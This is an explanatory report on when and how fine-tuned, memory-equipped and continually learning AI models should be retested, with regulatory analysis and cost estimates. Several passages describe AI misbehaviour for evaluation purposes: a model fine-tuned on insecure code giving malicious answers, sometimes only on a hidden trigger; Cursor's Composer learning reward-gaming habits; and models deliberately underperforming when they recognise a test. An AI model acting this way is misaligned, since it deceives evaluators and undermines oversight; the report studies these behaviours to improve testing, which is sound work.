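Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a less predictable effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained hidden security flaws. On a set of questions unrelated to programming, the new model gave malicious or alarming answers about a fifth of the time. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not, and neither did one trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user asked for it for a class, which suggests that the apparent intent behind the examples mattered. In another version, the bad behavior appeared only when the prompt contained a particular trigger phrase, so a retest without that phrase would have missed it.

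Both experiments concern a model's willingness to cause harm. Giving it new dangerous skills seems to take more work. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained the company's open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of small models. The models then withstood fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text, 1,500 times the amount in the committee's example.

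These models were much weaker than today's, so the amounts may not carry over. The difference between willingness and skill should still affect what a developer has to retest. If the first evaluation used a version with most safeguards removed, as the EU's Code of Practice allows, it already measured what the model could do for someone who removed them. A small fine-tuning run that weakens the safeguards would then call for a new test of the safeguards, but not necessarily another expensive biology study. If the first evaluation tested only the version with safeguards, even a fine-tuning run that costs 20 cents could make its results useless.

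### Measuring the change directly

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose comparing what the old and new versions do. One method scores both versions on several broad capabilities and adds up the differences:

d = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|

Here a and b are the scores of the original and altered versions on each of n capabilities. Suppose one update raises a model's programming score by 5 points and the next raises its biology score by 5. The total distance from the original is then 10, but the largest single difference is still 5. If a regulator looked only at the largest difference, a series of updates to different skills might never trigger a retest.

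That advantage depends on comparing each new version with the last fully tested version. If a developer compared it only with the version immediately before, ten one-point updates would each look negligible, even though together they could add up to a ten-point change.

Another method compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions and corrects for the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show:

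κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Cohen's κ measures how much two versions of a model agree beyond what chance would produce. If they agree 85 percent of the time and would agree 70 percent of the time by chance, κ is 0.5, where 1 means complete agreement. It can reveal changes that leave the overall score the same.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the capability scores because the EU's category is about general-purpose models, and a narrow improvement doesn't make a model generally different. But for dangerous capability evaluations, a narrow improvement may be what matters. A model that improved only at designing pathogens would barely raise its total score. Capability scores would also miss a model that had kept the same skills and lost its safeguards. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest adding measures of what a model tends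 to do, but leave that for future work.

It also leaves the threshold to policymakers. Whatever threshold they choose, a developer would have to run some tests to find out whether the rest were required. Measuring the computation used for fine-tuning is much cheaper, which helps explain why lawmakers rely on it.

### When developers update their own models

The one-third rule does not apply to a developer's changes to its own model. The Commission treats everything the developer does to the model after the large initial training run, including fine-tuning after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A new name or version number therefore doesn't end the developer's existing duties. The developer must assess systemic risk continuously, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions.

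An update can also bring a model under the law for the first time, because the EU and California both count later training toward their thresholds. For example, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. If its developer trains it with another 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the total exceeds the threshold, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks.

The European Commission's Code of Practice makes the continuous duty more specific. A company that signs it must update its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its original case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Those grounds could include further training, new tools, more computation per task or a serious incident. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the company repeats the full risk assessment before it updates the report. If the company made the change deliberately,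 it has to finish both before offering the changed model.

A company must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. The lighter checks continue between full assessments.

If a version qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", the company can skip the external evaluation that Kodama and Chen mention and, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, doesn't have to publish summaries of its framework and report for that version. Companies could overuse these exemptions, since they make the comparison themselves and save money if they find no important difference. A fine-tuned version with unchanged benchmark scores could look similarly safe even if, like the model trained on insecure code,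 it misbehaved only in situations that the benchmarks didn't cover.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a new transparency report before or when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. The law sets no time interval or amount of computation that triggers a new report. It leaves large developers to define "substantially modified" in their own safety frameworks, so a company that defines the term narrowly will have fewer reports to write and probably fewer tests to run.

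The company must still follow its published framework and review it at least once a year. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law mostly doesn't cover customers who fine-tune a model, because it defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 FLOP of computation.

### The intervals in developers' own policies

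Some companies have set their own numerical triggers for retesting. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) reported that Anthropic's policy at the time required full testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of fine-tuning. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, so a model trained twice as efficiently counts as if it had used twice as much computation.

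OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since rewritten their frameworks.

If effective compute grew tenfold in a year, a rule requiring a new test at each doubling would trigger three tests, while a rule requiring one at each fourfold or sixfold increase would trigger only one. Nobody appears to have published evidence that any of these multiples matches the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

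The time limits are more useful for small updates. A developer could fine-tune a model every week for years without quadrupling its computation, but a six-month limit would still require two full tests a year. However, a dangerous change made in the first week after a test could go unexamined for almost six months, unless lighter checks found it.

A retest can cost a developer more than the price of running it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains that companies commit to stronger security and safeguards when a model approaches certain capability thresholds. A company that tests more often may therefore have to pay for those measures sooner.

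### Models that change only through memory

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its computer networks. Over a year, the agent saves thousands of notes about which methods worked and reads the relevant ones before each new task. Its weights have not changed since its release, but it may now be much better at finding weaknesses in a network.

The one-third rule can't apply to saved notes, because saving them uses no training computation. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that this kind of memory changes only the input the model reads, not the model itself, although it might count as a change to the wider AI system. That is technically correct, but it does little to address concerns about what the agent can do. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, models that had never learned about biological threats could still use such information when it appeared in their prompts.

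The Code of Practice comes closer to covering this agent. It applies to models, not AI systems, but companies are expected to consider the software that others will foreseeably build their models into. If the developer itself added the memory, a material change in what the agent could do would be grounds for updating the report. But the developer would first have to notice the change, and there is no obvious time to check when an agent learns gradually. The six-month update would provide one, unless the developer concluded that the model hadn't changed.

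Under SB 53, the answer depends on whether the developer's framework treats memory as a substantial modification. Even if it does, the report is due when the developer deploys a modified version, and an agent that improves a little every day may never have a new version to deploy.

SB 1047 had the clearest wording, defining a post-training modification to include giving a model "access to tools or data", which would cover a store of saved notes. A developer would have had to explain in advance how its tests addressed the risk from such modifications. It would also have had to account for changes in the model's capabilities when it reviewed its safety protocol each year, though not necessarily by testing the agent again.

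Under a separate EU rule, an AI system in a high-risk use, such as school admissions, needs a new assessment after any substantial modification, whether or not its weights have changed. Changes from continued learning don't count as substantial if the provider described them in advance and the first assessment covered them. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably predict such changes for models that keep training, because the effect depends on data the models haven't seen yet.

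General-purpose agents fit this rule badly for another reason. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, points out that their intended purpose is harder to identify, so it is harder to tell when a change has moved them into a high-risk use. The network agent might never be put to such a use. If a customer had built the agent's memory, the customer would have no duty to evaluate the model, and the developer might not know the memory existed.

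## How does the cost grow when many adapted or continually learning versions must be tested?

Under current rules, most fine-tuned models and most agents with stored memory never need a new evaluation. If a law required one for every version, the yearly cost would be:

Yearly cost = F + (V × n × c)

Here F is the cost of building and updating the tests, V is the number of distinct versions, n is the number of tests each version needs in a year, and c is the cost of one test.

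No one controls all four terms. The developer or safety institute that writes the tests controls F. V depends largely on customers, who can make new versions whenever they like. The law's retest trigger sets n, unless lawmakers leave the trigger to developers, as California mostly does. c depends on what lawmakers require a test to include and on the prices of computation and expert time. The total can also include the same test more than once, because, as Hugging Face describes, a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same benchmark on the same model.

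The fixed cost is a larger share of the total when there are few versions. Suppose the fixed cost F is $3 million, roughly what METR thinks the biology benchmark LAB-Bench cost to create, and the cost per test c is the middle price of $1 million. Testing one version once then costs $4 million in total, and three-quarters of that is fixed. Testing 1,000 versions once each costs about $1 billion, and only 0.3 percent of that is fixed.

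### From one test to a thousand

The Future Society estimated a compliance cost of €1.41 million and an investment of €1.99 billion for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The table counts the full compliance cost for every test and sets F to zero. The last column uses a smaller investment figure of €205 million, which includes only the hardware value used up by the training run.

| Case | Tests in a year | Cost | Share of €1.99 billion | Share of €205 million |
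|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, tested once | 1 | €1.41 million | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| One model, tested daily | 365 | €516 million | 26% | 252% |
| 1,000 versions, each tested once | 1,000 | €1.41 billion | 71% | 690% |

The Future Society's claim that compliance costs are negligible therefore holds for the single test it priced, but not for hundreds of tests. The total number of tests is the number of versions (V) multiplied by the number of times each is tested (n), so testing 1,000 versions every day for a year would take 365,000 tests and cost €516 billion.

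These figures are somewhat too high, because €360,000 of the €1.41 million pays for documentation and a quality management system, which a company wouldn't have to set up again for every test. If F includes that sum, each test costs €1.05 million. Daily testing then costs 19 percent of the larger investment figure, and testing 1,000 versions costs 53 percent.

The prices of a full test suite give a wider range. At the memo's exchange rate, €1.99 billion is about $2.17 billion.

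| Case | Low: $100,000 per test | Middle: $1 million | High: $7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.3% |
| One model, tested daily | $36.5 million (1.7%) | $365 million (17%) | $2.6 billion (118%) |
| 1,000 versions, each tested once | $100 million (4.6%) | $1 billion (46%) | $7 billion (323%) |

A large developer could afford the low price every day, but that price covers only automated tests. Paying the high price daily would not be feasible in practice, because it would mean starting a new eight-week trial every day.

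Ordinary benchmarks are far cheaper. At about $4,400 per model, running the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's benchmarks on 1,000 versions would cost $4.4 million, or 0.2 percent of the investment. This estimate may be too high for versions that need only one configuration, because Kapoor and colleagues tested some models with several scaffolds or reasoning settings. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at about $800. The paper's total of $46,000 for 242 runs is close to the leaderboard's original $40,000, but this confirms very little because the paper took its costs from the leaderboard, although Hugging Face calls it an independent reproduction.

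The cost is low because none of these benchmarks tests for dangerous capabilities, and Kapoor and colleagues left cybersecurity for future work. Good results for 1,000 versions would therefore be weak evidence that none of them could help an attacker. Adding the automated cyber, biology and research tests included in the low price raises the computing cost to about $26,000 per version, or $26 million for 1,000 versions. That is 1.2 percent of the investment, before paying anyone to run the tests or interpret the results.

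Even the cheap benchmarks have been too expensive to run on every model and scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the leaderboard held 29,923 runs on 54 models, but only nine models had results on every benchmark. It attributes the many missing combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark to cost.

### A precedent from 2023

The same problem arises with Pythia, a family of small open language models built for studying how models change during training. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 models in eight sizes, each with 154 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different stages of training. That makes 2,464 checkpoints that someone could test as separate models.

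Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, cited Pythia when they warned that testing checkpoints may cost more than the original training. They gave no calculation, but Biderman and colleagues published their training times in GPU-hours (hours of use of one graphics processor). Dividing those by the number of checkpoints shows how long a test can be before testing overtakes training:

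| Pythia models | GPU-hours to train | Checkpoints | Break-even GPU-hours per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest (70 million parameters) | 510 | 154 | 3.3 |
| Largest (12 billion parameters) | 72,300 | 154 | 469 |
| All 16 models | 272,140 | 2,464 | 110 |

Hugging Face quotes an IBM estimate that HELM, a broad set of language benchmarks, can take up to 1,000 GPU-hours on a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, testing every checkpoint of the largest Pythia model would take 154,000 GPU-hours, more than twice as many as training it took. With a test that takes only a few GPU-hours per checkpoint, testing would take more compute than training only for the smallest models.

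Frontier models have a much higher break-even point because they cost more to train. At The Future Society's prices, the total cost of testing exceeds the €1.99 billion investment after about 1,400 tests, or the hardware's depreciation alone after 145 tests. A developer that tested its model daily would reach 145 tests in less than five months.

### Products that keep learning

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, already releases new weights faster than that. It trains its Composer model on how customers react to the code the model writes. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from real use, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, and runs the result through its own tests. If performance hasn't dropped significantly, it releases the new version. The whole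 cycle takes about five hours.

At that pace, Cursor could release about 1,750 versions a year. Testing all of them would cost about €2.5 billion at The Future Society's price, while running the leaderboard's benchmarks on them would cost $7.7 million. Cursor's own tests must be quick to fit into the cycle, and Jackson and colleagues don't mention any tests for dangerous capabilities.

Some of the changes were unwelcome. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer had used a tool incorrectly. Composer therefore avoided a penalty whenever it made a broken tool call on a task it would probably have failed, and training reinforced the habit. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Neither habit was dangerous, but both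 show that a model can acquire behavior after release that no earlier evaluation could have found.

Composer appears to be the clearest public example of a widely used model whose weights change continually. Other companies are working toward something similar. The startup Engram further trains pretrained models on each customer's information, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram's founders describe putting a team's knowledge directly into the weights. If this approach became common, every customer would have a different model.

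Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) acknowledges that, for now, most agents accumulate knowledge in text, such as notes and instruction files. When Engram trained models to make better use of a fixed set of notes, their accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Engram sells this kind of training, so it has a reason to publicize large gains. Still, the result suggests that testers can't judge an agent's memory separately from its weights, because the same notes may be much more useful to one version than to another.

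### How many versions are there?

Only the companies that host closed models know how many fine-tuned versions exist. In April 2024, OpenAI reported that thousands of organizations had used its service to train hundreds of thousands of models since the previous August. No newer total seems to be public.

The number of adapted versions may now be falling. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI told active customers of its fine-tuning service that they could start new training jobs only until January 6, 2027, according to a notice quoted in the forum post *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Existing versions will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. In February, however, Microsoft announced that current customers could continue to fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on its platform (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*).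 Hundreds of customers had used fine-tuned versions of these two models.

More public evidence is available on open-weight models. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's in an August 2026 report, according to Constellation Research. A derivative is a model made by altering another one. Users added about 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day during the first seven months of the year.

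Counts of adapted models vary by source. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* points out that this is about twice the number Hugging Face found on its own site. Alibaba may be including models hosted elsewhere. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* counts only derivatives with more than five downloads, which leaves out abandoned experiments. Many other derivatives are compressed copies, which usually have no new abilities. Hugging Face (2026) hosts more than 2 million public models, including originals as well as derivatives.

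People have made at least about 430,000 adapted versions with their own weights, counting the Qwen and Google derivatives and at least 200,000 versions made with OpenAI's service. Some no longer exist, but the count leaves out other open model families and everything companies keep on their own computers, so the number ever made could easily exceed a million.

Very few derivatives of open models would need a test under current law, because most start from models much smaller than the frontier and few modifications cross the EU's one-third threshold. The versions of frontier models that developers release themselves probably number in the dozens.

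Stored memory makes a count of versions almost meaningless. If 100 million people use an assistant that keeps notes on each of them, there are 100 million combinations of model and memory, and any conversation can change one. Most of the differences don't matter for safety. A note that someone prefers short answers won't help anyone attack a computer network, but a year of notes on successful break-ins might. To find the few memories that matter, a tester would have to read users' private notes or run tests with them. Tools add more combinations, since an agent with ten optional tools can run with 1,024 different sets.

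The table below shows what one test per version would cost under different definitions of a version.

| What counts as a version | Number | At $4,400 each (ordinary benchmarks) | At $1 million each (middle price) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models that developers release (assumed) | 30 | $132,000 | $30 million |
| One product's updates, every five hours for a year | 1,750 | $7.7 million | $1.75 billion |
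| New Qwen derivatives in a year, at 200 a day | 73,000 | $321 million | $73 billion |
| Known adapted versions, minimum | 430,000 | $1.9 billion | $430 billion |
| Users with their own stored memory (assumed) | 100 million | $440 billion | $100 trillion |

The high price of a full test suite is 70 times the low price, but the largest number of versions in this table is more than 3 million times the smallest. How a law defines a version could therefore affect the total cost far more than which tests it requires.

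### What more computers can't speed up

A company with enough money can run automated tests on many versions at once. Kapoor and colleagues cut their benchmarking time from weeks to hours this way. Expert judgment and studies with human participants don't speed up in the same way.

The internal tests in The Future Society's estimate take about 2.2 person-years per version, or 2,200 person-years for 1,000 versions. The external tests take another 57 expert-days per version on average, including repeats, so 1,000 versions would need 57,000 expert-days, or about 250 experts working for a year.

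If more developers competed for the same scarce experts, the experts' fees would rise, and the formula would underestimate the total cost because it treats c as constant. If the daily rate tripled from $3,000 to $9,000, the cost per test would rise by about €315,000, to €1.73 million, and testing 1,000 versions would cost €315 million more.

Laboratory trials would be even harder to repeat. The large biology trial needed 77 novices to use the AI models. Even if all versions shared one control group, testing 1,000 versions separately would take 77,000 new participants, each for eight weeks.

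A model that keeps learning creates another problem, because it may change before the test is over:

Versions released during a test = length of the test / time between updates

| Test | Length | Versions released meanwhile, at one every five hours |
|---|---|---|
| One long attempt at a simulated cyberattack | 10 hours | 2 |
| Minimum access that the EU's Code recommends | 20 business days | 134 |
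| Laboratory trial with novices | 8 weeks | 269 |
| External test in The Future Society's memo | 3 months | 438 |

The last column also shows how many tests would have to run at the same time if every version needed one. With 20-day tests, a company would need 134 teams of evaluators, each starting on a new version as soon as it finished the previous one.

Testers can examine a saved copy of the weights, which won't change, but customers will be using a later version by the time testing ends. How much this matters depends on how quickly the model's abilities and behavior change. The old result is probably still useful if 134 small updates only make the model better at formatting code, but it could be badly out of date if they gradually reinforce a bad habit, as happened with Composer's clarifying questions.

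The company could instead hold back each update until testers had approved it. If each test took 20 business days, Cursor could release 13 updates a year, compared with up to 1,750. The delay would also undermine the training method if the company trained many steps ahead while its customers used an old version. Jackson and colleagues want to train each version on data that the same version produced, because data from an older version makes training harder and raises the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps.

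### Who pays when customers make the versions?

If a hospital fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, charging the hospital for the test would encourage it to make only versions worth testing, since it decides whether to make them. But fine-tuning can cost less than 20 cents, as it did in the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment. Even ordinary benchmarks, at $4,400, would cost 22,000 times as much as the fine-tuning, and a full test suite at the middle price would cost 5 million times as much. Many customers would give up or switch to an open-weight model they could alter without telling anyone.

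The developer could pay for the tests and recover the money from all its customers. Running the ordinary benchmarks on 200,000 versions would cost $880 million, and customers who never fine-tuned a model would pay part of it. The developer could also avoid the expense by closing its fine-tuning service. OpenAI has decided to wind down fine-tuning, although nothing in its notice suggests that testing costs were the reason.

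With open-weight models, the original developer can't pass on the cost because it doesn't sell the derivatives and may not know they exist. The people who make them include hobbyists who couldn't afford any test. A law could instead forbid websites to host untested models. At 200 new Qwen derivatives a day, ordinary benchmarks would then cost $880,000 a day for that family alone. Websites would probably require uploaders to prove that their models had been tested, which would keep most hobbyists off those sites but not stop them from sharing models elsewhere.

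The case for charging the company that adapts the model is stronger when that company sells the result. Chowdhry (2026), in *Cursor*, reports that Cursor's Composer 2.5 starts from the same open weights as Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor collects the data, trains the new versions and decides when to release them, while Moonshot may never see them. Cursor, unlike Moonshot, can also reduce the testing bill by releasing fewer updates.

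Engram's approach involves three parties: the developer of the pretrained model, Engram, and the customer whose information goes into the weights. Engram does the training, so it could run the tests most easily. But a version trained on a law firm's files may reveal confidential information to anyone who tests it, so the customer would have to approve the testers and might have to pay for a secure place for the testing.

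One workable way to divide the cost in the formula is for the original developer to pay F, because it can build the tests once and let everyone use them, and for the company that changes a model to pay c for each new version. That company would then have a reason to combine small updates, but also to call its changes too small to count, so somebody else would have to check. Under the EU's one-third rule, most companies that change a model currently owe nothing.

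Individual users could not afford tests of their own stored memory. A single run of ordinary benchmarks costs $4,400, which is more than 18 years of a $20 monthly subscription. The company that operates the service would have to pay, and it would probably turn the memory off to avoid the expense.

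## How far can the cost of repeated testing be reduced?

The yearly cost of retesting, F + (V × n × c), falls if each test gets cheaper or if fewer versions need testing. Researchers have cut the cost of some tests by 99 percent, but mostly for ordinary benchmarks, which are used to compare models. A regulator needs more evidence than that to determine whether a version has become dangerous.

### Shorter tests

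Most benchmark questions provide little information about any particular model, because nearly all models get them right or nearly all get them wrong. Perlitz and colleagues exploited this on HELM, a broad language benchmark with 65,000 examples. They gave each new model a few examples and tested further only those models that seemed to be near the top. This cut computation by up to 200-fold with little change to the ranking. They could safely drop examples but not whole subjects, because a different choice of subjects would often have changed the ranking.

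Item response theory, which comes from the testing of people, offers a more exact way to choose questions. It estimates the chance that a model passes a question as:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The information that one answer gives about θ is a² × P × (1 − P), which peaks when the model has an even chance of passing. If a is 2, a question the model passes half the time has a value of 1, while one it passes 95 percent of the time has a value of 0.19. Testers can use these values to build a fixed short list, or let software pick each question based on the model's earlier answers, which is called adaptive testing.

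Two groups applied item response theory to safety benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which has authors from AISI, used answers from 192 models. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) included WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge linked to bioweapons. For agents, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* kept only the tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier agents had solved, and *cua-speedrun* (2026) picked 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer.

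| Test | Kept | Reduction | What the short test reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | Varies by model | 100- to 200-fold | Nearly the same ranking |
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, OR-Bench-Hard (refusals) | About 10 questions each, out of 296 to 1,318 | 30- to 130-fold | Ranking, with a correlation of 0.92 to 0.94 |
| WMDP-Bio | 78 of 1,273 questions | 16-fold | Ranking, with a correlation of 0.90 |
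| Seven agent benchmarks | 373 of 1,006 tasks | 2.7-fold | Ranking, with a correlation of 0.93 to 0.95 |
| OSWorld | 50 of 295 tasks | 5.9-fold | Two of the three best combinations of speed and performance |

For individual agent benchmarks, the reduction ranged from 1.8- to 3.3-fold, though Hugging Face reports it as 2- to 3.5-fold. The OSWorld result suggests that larger reductions are possible, but it covers only nine models.

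Much of the saving comes simply from asking fewer questions, and choosing them adaptively adds less than the table implies. On WMDP-Bio, 78 random questions gave a correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.90 for the adaptive test. With 50 questions, random selection did as well as adaptive testing or better on five of the eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied.

WMDP-Bio is the only test in the table that measures dangerous knowledge, and each of its questions takes a single answer. Nobody appears to have published a shortened version of a long cyber exercise that still reliably shows whether a model is dangerous.

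The bigger problem is that a ranking compares models only with each other, not with a fixed threshold. Suppose a regulator considers a model dangerous once it can solve 20 of 100 attack tasks. Three models solve 10, 14 and 18 of them, and a year later their successors solve 30, 34 and 38. A short test could rank the models within each group correctly without showing that all three newer models had passed the threshold.

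Dropping the hardest tasks can hide dangerous capabilities. Few agents can solve these tasks, so they contribute little to a ranking, but they may include the attacks that the regulator fears. If they do, the shortened test could miss that a new version of a model has learned to break into a whole network. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* also found that its short tests predicted absolute scores poorly in new conditions. At best, they explained 90 percent of the variation in full scores when predicting for one new agent at a time, but 65 percent when the scaffold was new. The paper advises against using the method for absolute claims about capability.

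A short test for a danger threshold would use questions close in difficulty to that threshold. To calibrate them, testers would need results from models near or above the threshold, and for the most serious dangers such models may not exist yet. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues add that a short test only reproduces the full benchmark's results. It doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in use, or that the same questions will still be informative for future models.

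Testers may get more reliable results from a limited budget if they vary the conditions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimates that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a ranking from 0.44 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect. Spreading tasks this way could cut the cost of reaching a given reliability by up to 83 percent. Adding more tasks of the same kind helps much less when testers have tried only a few scaffolds. These are projections from ordinary benchmarks, and they too concern rankings.

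### A cheap screen before the full suite

A regulator could require a cheap test for every version and the full suite only for versions that look suspicious. Suppose there are 4,000 retests a year, the screen costs $5,000, the full suite costs $1 million, and the screen flags 2 percent of versions:

4,000 × ($5,000 + 0.02 × $1,000,000) = $100 million

Screening would cost $20 million and full suites for the 2 percent of versions flagged would cost $80 million, for a total of $100 million. Running the full suite on every version would cost $4 billion. The share of versions flagged affects the total more than the price of the screen does. If the screen flagged 10 percent, the total would rise to $420 million, while making the screen free would only lower it to $80 million.

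At least one developer has adopted such a rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company that promises in-depth evaluations only if preliminary ones "cannot rule out proficiency in hazardous capabilities".

The number of dangerous versions the screen misses depends on its sensitivity, the share of dangerous versions it flags. The table assumes that 40 of the 4,000 versions are dangerous and that the full suite would catch all of them. The last column divides the extra $3.9 billion cost of running the full suite on every version by the number of additional dangerous versions this would catch.

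| Sensitivity | Dangerous versions caught | Dangerous versions missed | Harmless versions flagged | Extra cost per additional version caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36 | 4 | 44 | $975 million |
| 70% | 28 | 12 | 52 | $325 million |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 60 | $195 million |

The regulator pays $100 million in every row, so the bill gives no hint of how well the screen works.

At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, a $5,000 screen could include five attempts at each of the institute's 95 narrow cyber tasks, with almost nothing left for biology. If a model version succeeds at a dangerous task one time in ten, there is only a 41 percent chance that it will succeed at least once in five attempts.

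Question lists might replace some of the agent tests. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) used small sets of questions from 19 ordinary benchmarks to predict how 14 models would score on four agent benchmarks. The predictions were off by less than 4 percentage points on average and ranked about 85 percent of model pairs correctly, at less than 1 percent of the cost of running the agent benchmarks. However, none of the four agent benchmarks measures dangerous capabilities. The method also relies on models that are better at answering questions being better agents too, and a customer who fine-tunes a model only for hacking could break that link.

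To measure a screen's sensitivity, testers need positive controls, which are models they already know to be dangerous. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. If a screen flags all n independent controls, testers can be 95 percent confident that its sensitivity is at least:

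0.05^(1/n)

Detecting all of 10 controls would support a sensitivity of at least 74 percent, and detecting all of 29 would support at least 90 percent. Screening 29 controls would cost $145,000, and building them would cost more. The controls also have to resemble the dangerous versions that people will actually make.

A model might also do badly on purpose when it recognizes a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues simulated this by instructing models to be as cautious as possible during an evaluation. A check for odd patterns of answers caught at least 90 percent of cases in which a model changed its behavior on some of the questions, but only 35 percent of cases in which it did so on all of them. Adding a 40-question comparison with the model's earlier results raised detection to between 94 and 97 percent. A model trained to hide its abilities might be much harder to catch than one following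 an instruction. The pattern check also had a 10 percent false alarm rate, which would send about 400 of the 4,000 versions to a $1 million suite.

### Testing a random sample

Another way to save money is to run the full suite on a few versions chosen at random. If a share p of all versions would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen ones all pass is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent would fail, the regulator needs a sample so large that a clean result would be unlikely at a failure rate of 1 percent:

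0.99^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

So 299 passes are enough. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1 percent takes 2,995.

The required sample size hardly depends on how many versions exist. At $1 million each, 299 tests cost $299 million, whether the sample is drawn from 4,000 versions or from the 430,000 adapted versions known to exist. But 1 percent of 430,000 is 4,300, so even if no version in the sample proved dangerous, thousands of the others could be.

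Sampling therefore works for common faults, such as safeguards that often weaken during fine-tuning, but it is a poor way to find a single dangerous version. If only one of 4,000 versions is dangerous, a sample of 299 has a 7.5 percent chance of including it, and raising that chance to 95 percent would require testing 3,800 versions.

The calculation fails if someone deliberately hides a dangerous version, for example by keeping it out of the pool. A version may also behave well until a prompt contains a secret trigger phrase, as one of the models that researchers fine-tuned on insecure code did. If the full suite detects only half of the dangerous versions, the required sample doubles to 598, and if it detects none, no sample is large enough.

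The versions must also be independent. Models that different customers fine-tune on similar data will tend to pass or fail together. Kaur describes a standard correction for related test prompts, which applies equally well to related versions:

Effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the size of each group of related versions and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 299 versions provide about as much information as 157 independent ones. A test with no failures would then rule out failure rates above 1.9 percent instead of 1 percent.

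The same arithmetic limits what a test can reveal about one version. A model that answers one prompt in 1,000 harmfully would have a 59 percent chance of getting through AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, without a failure. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, still short of the 2,995 needed. A clean result also applies only to the conditions of the test. One such condition is temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. In an experiment in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), a model gave no harmful answers at one temperature and four at another.

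Random tests could also check a screen, but they would be expensive. Suppose the screen in the earlier example has caught 36 dangerous versions, and the regulator runs the full suite on 299 of the 3,920 versions that it cleared. Even if all 299 pass, the cleared versions could include as many as 39 dangerous ones, so the screen's sensitivity could be as low as 48 percent. The 29 positive controls would give a better estimate of sensitivity and cost far less, provided they were realistic.

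### Testing the worst version of a family

Testers can also build the most dangerous version of a model that someone could plausibly make, test it, and treat the result as an upper limit on how dangerous the other versions could be. Wallace and colleagues did this with OpenAI's gpt-oss. Unlike most work on cheaper testing, theirs used actual tests for dangerous capabilities.

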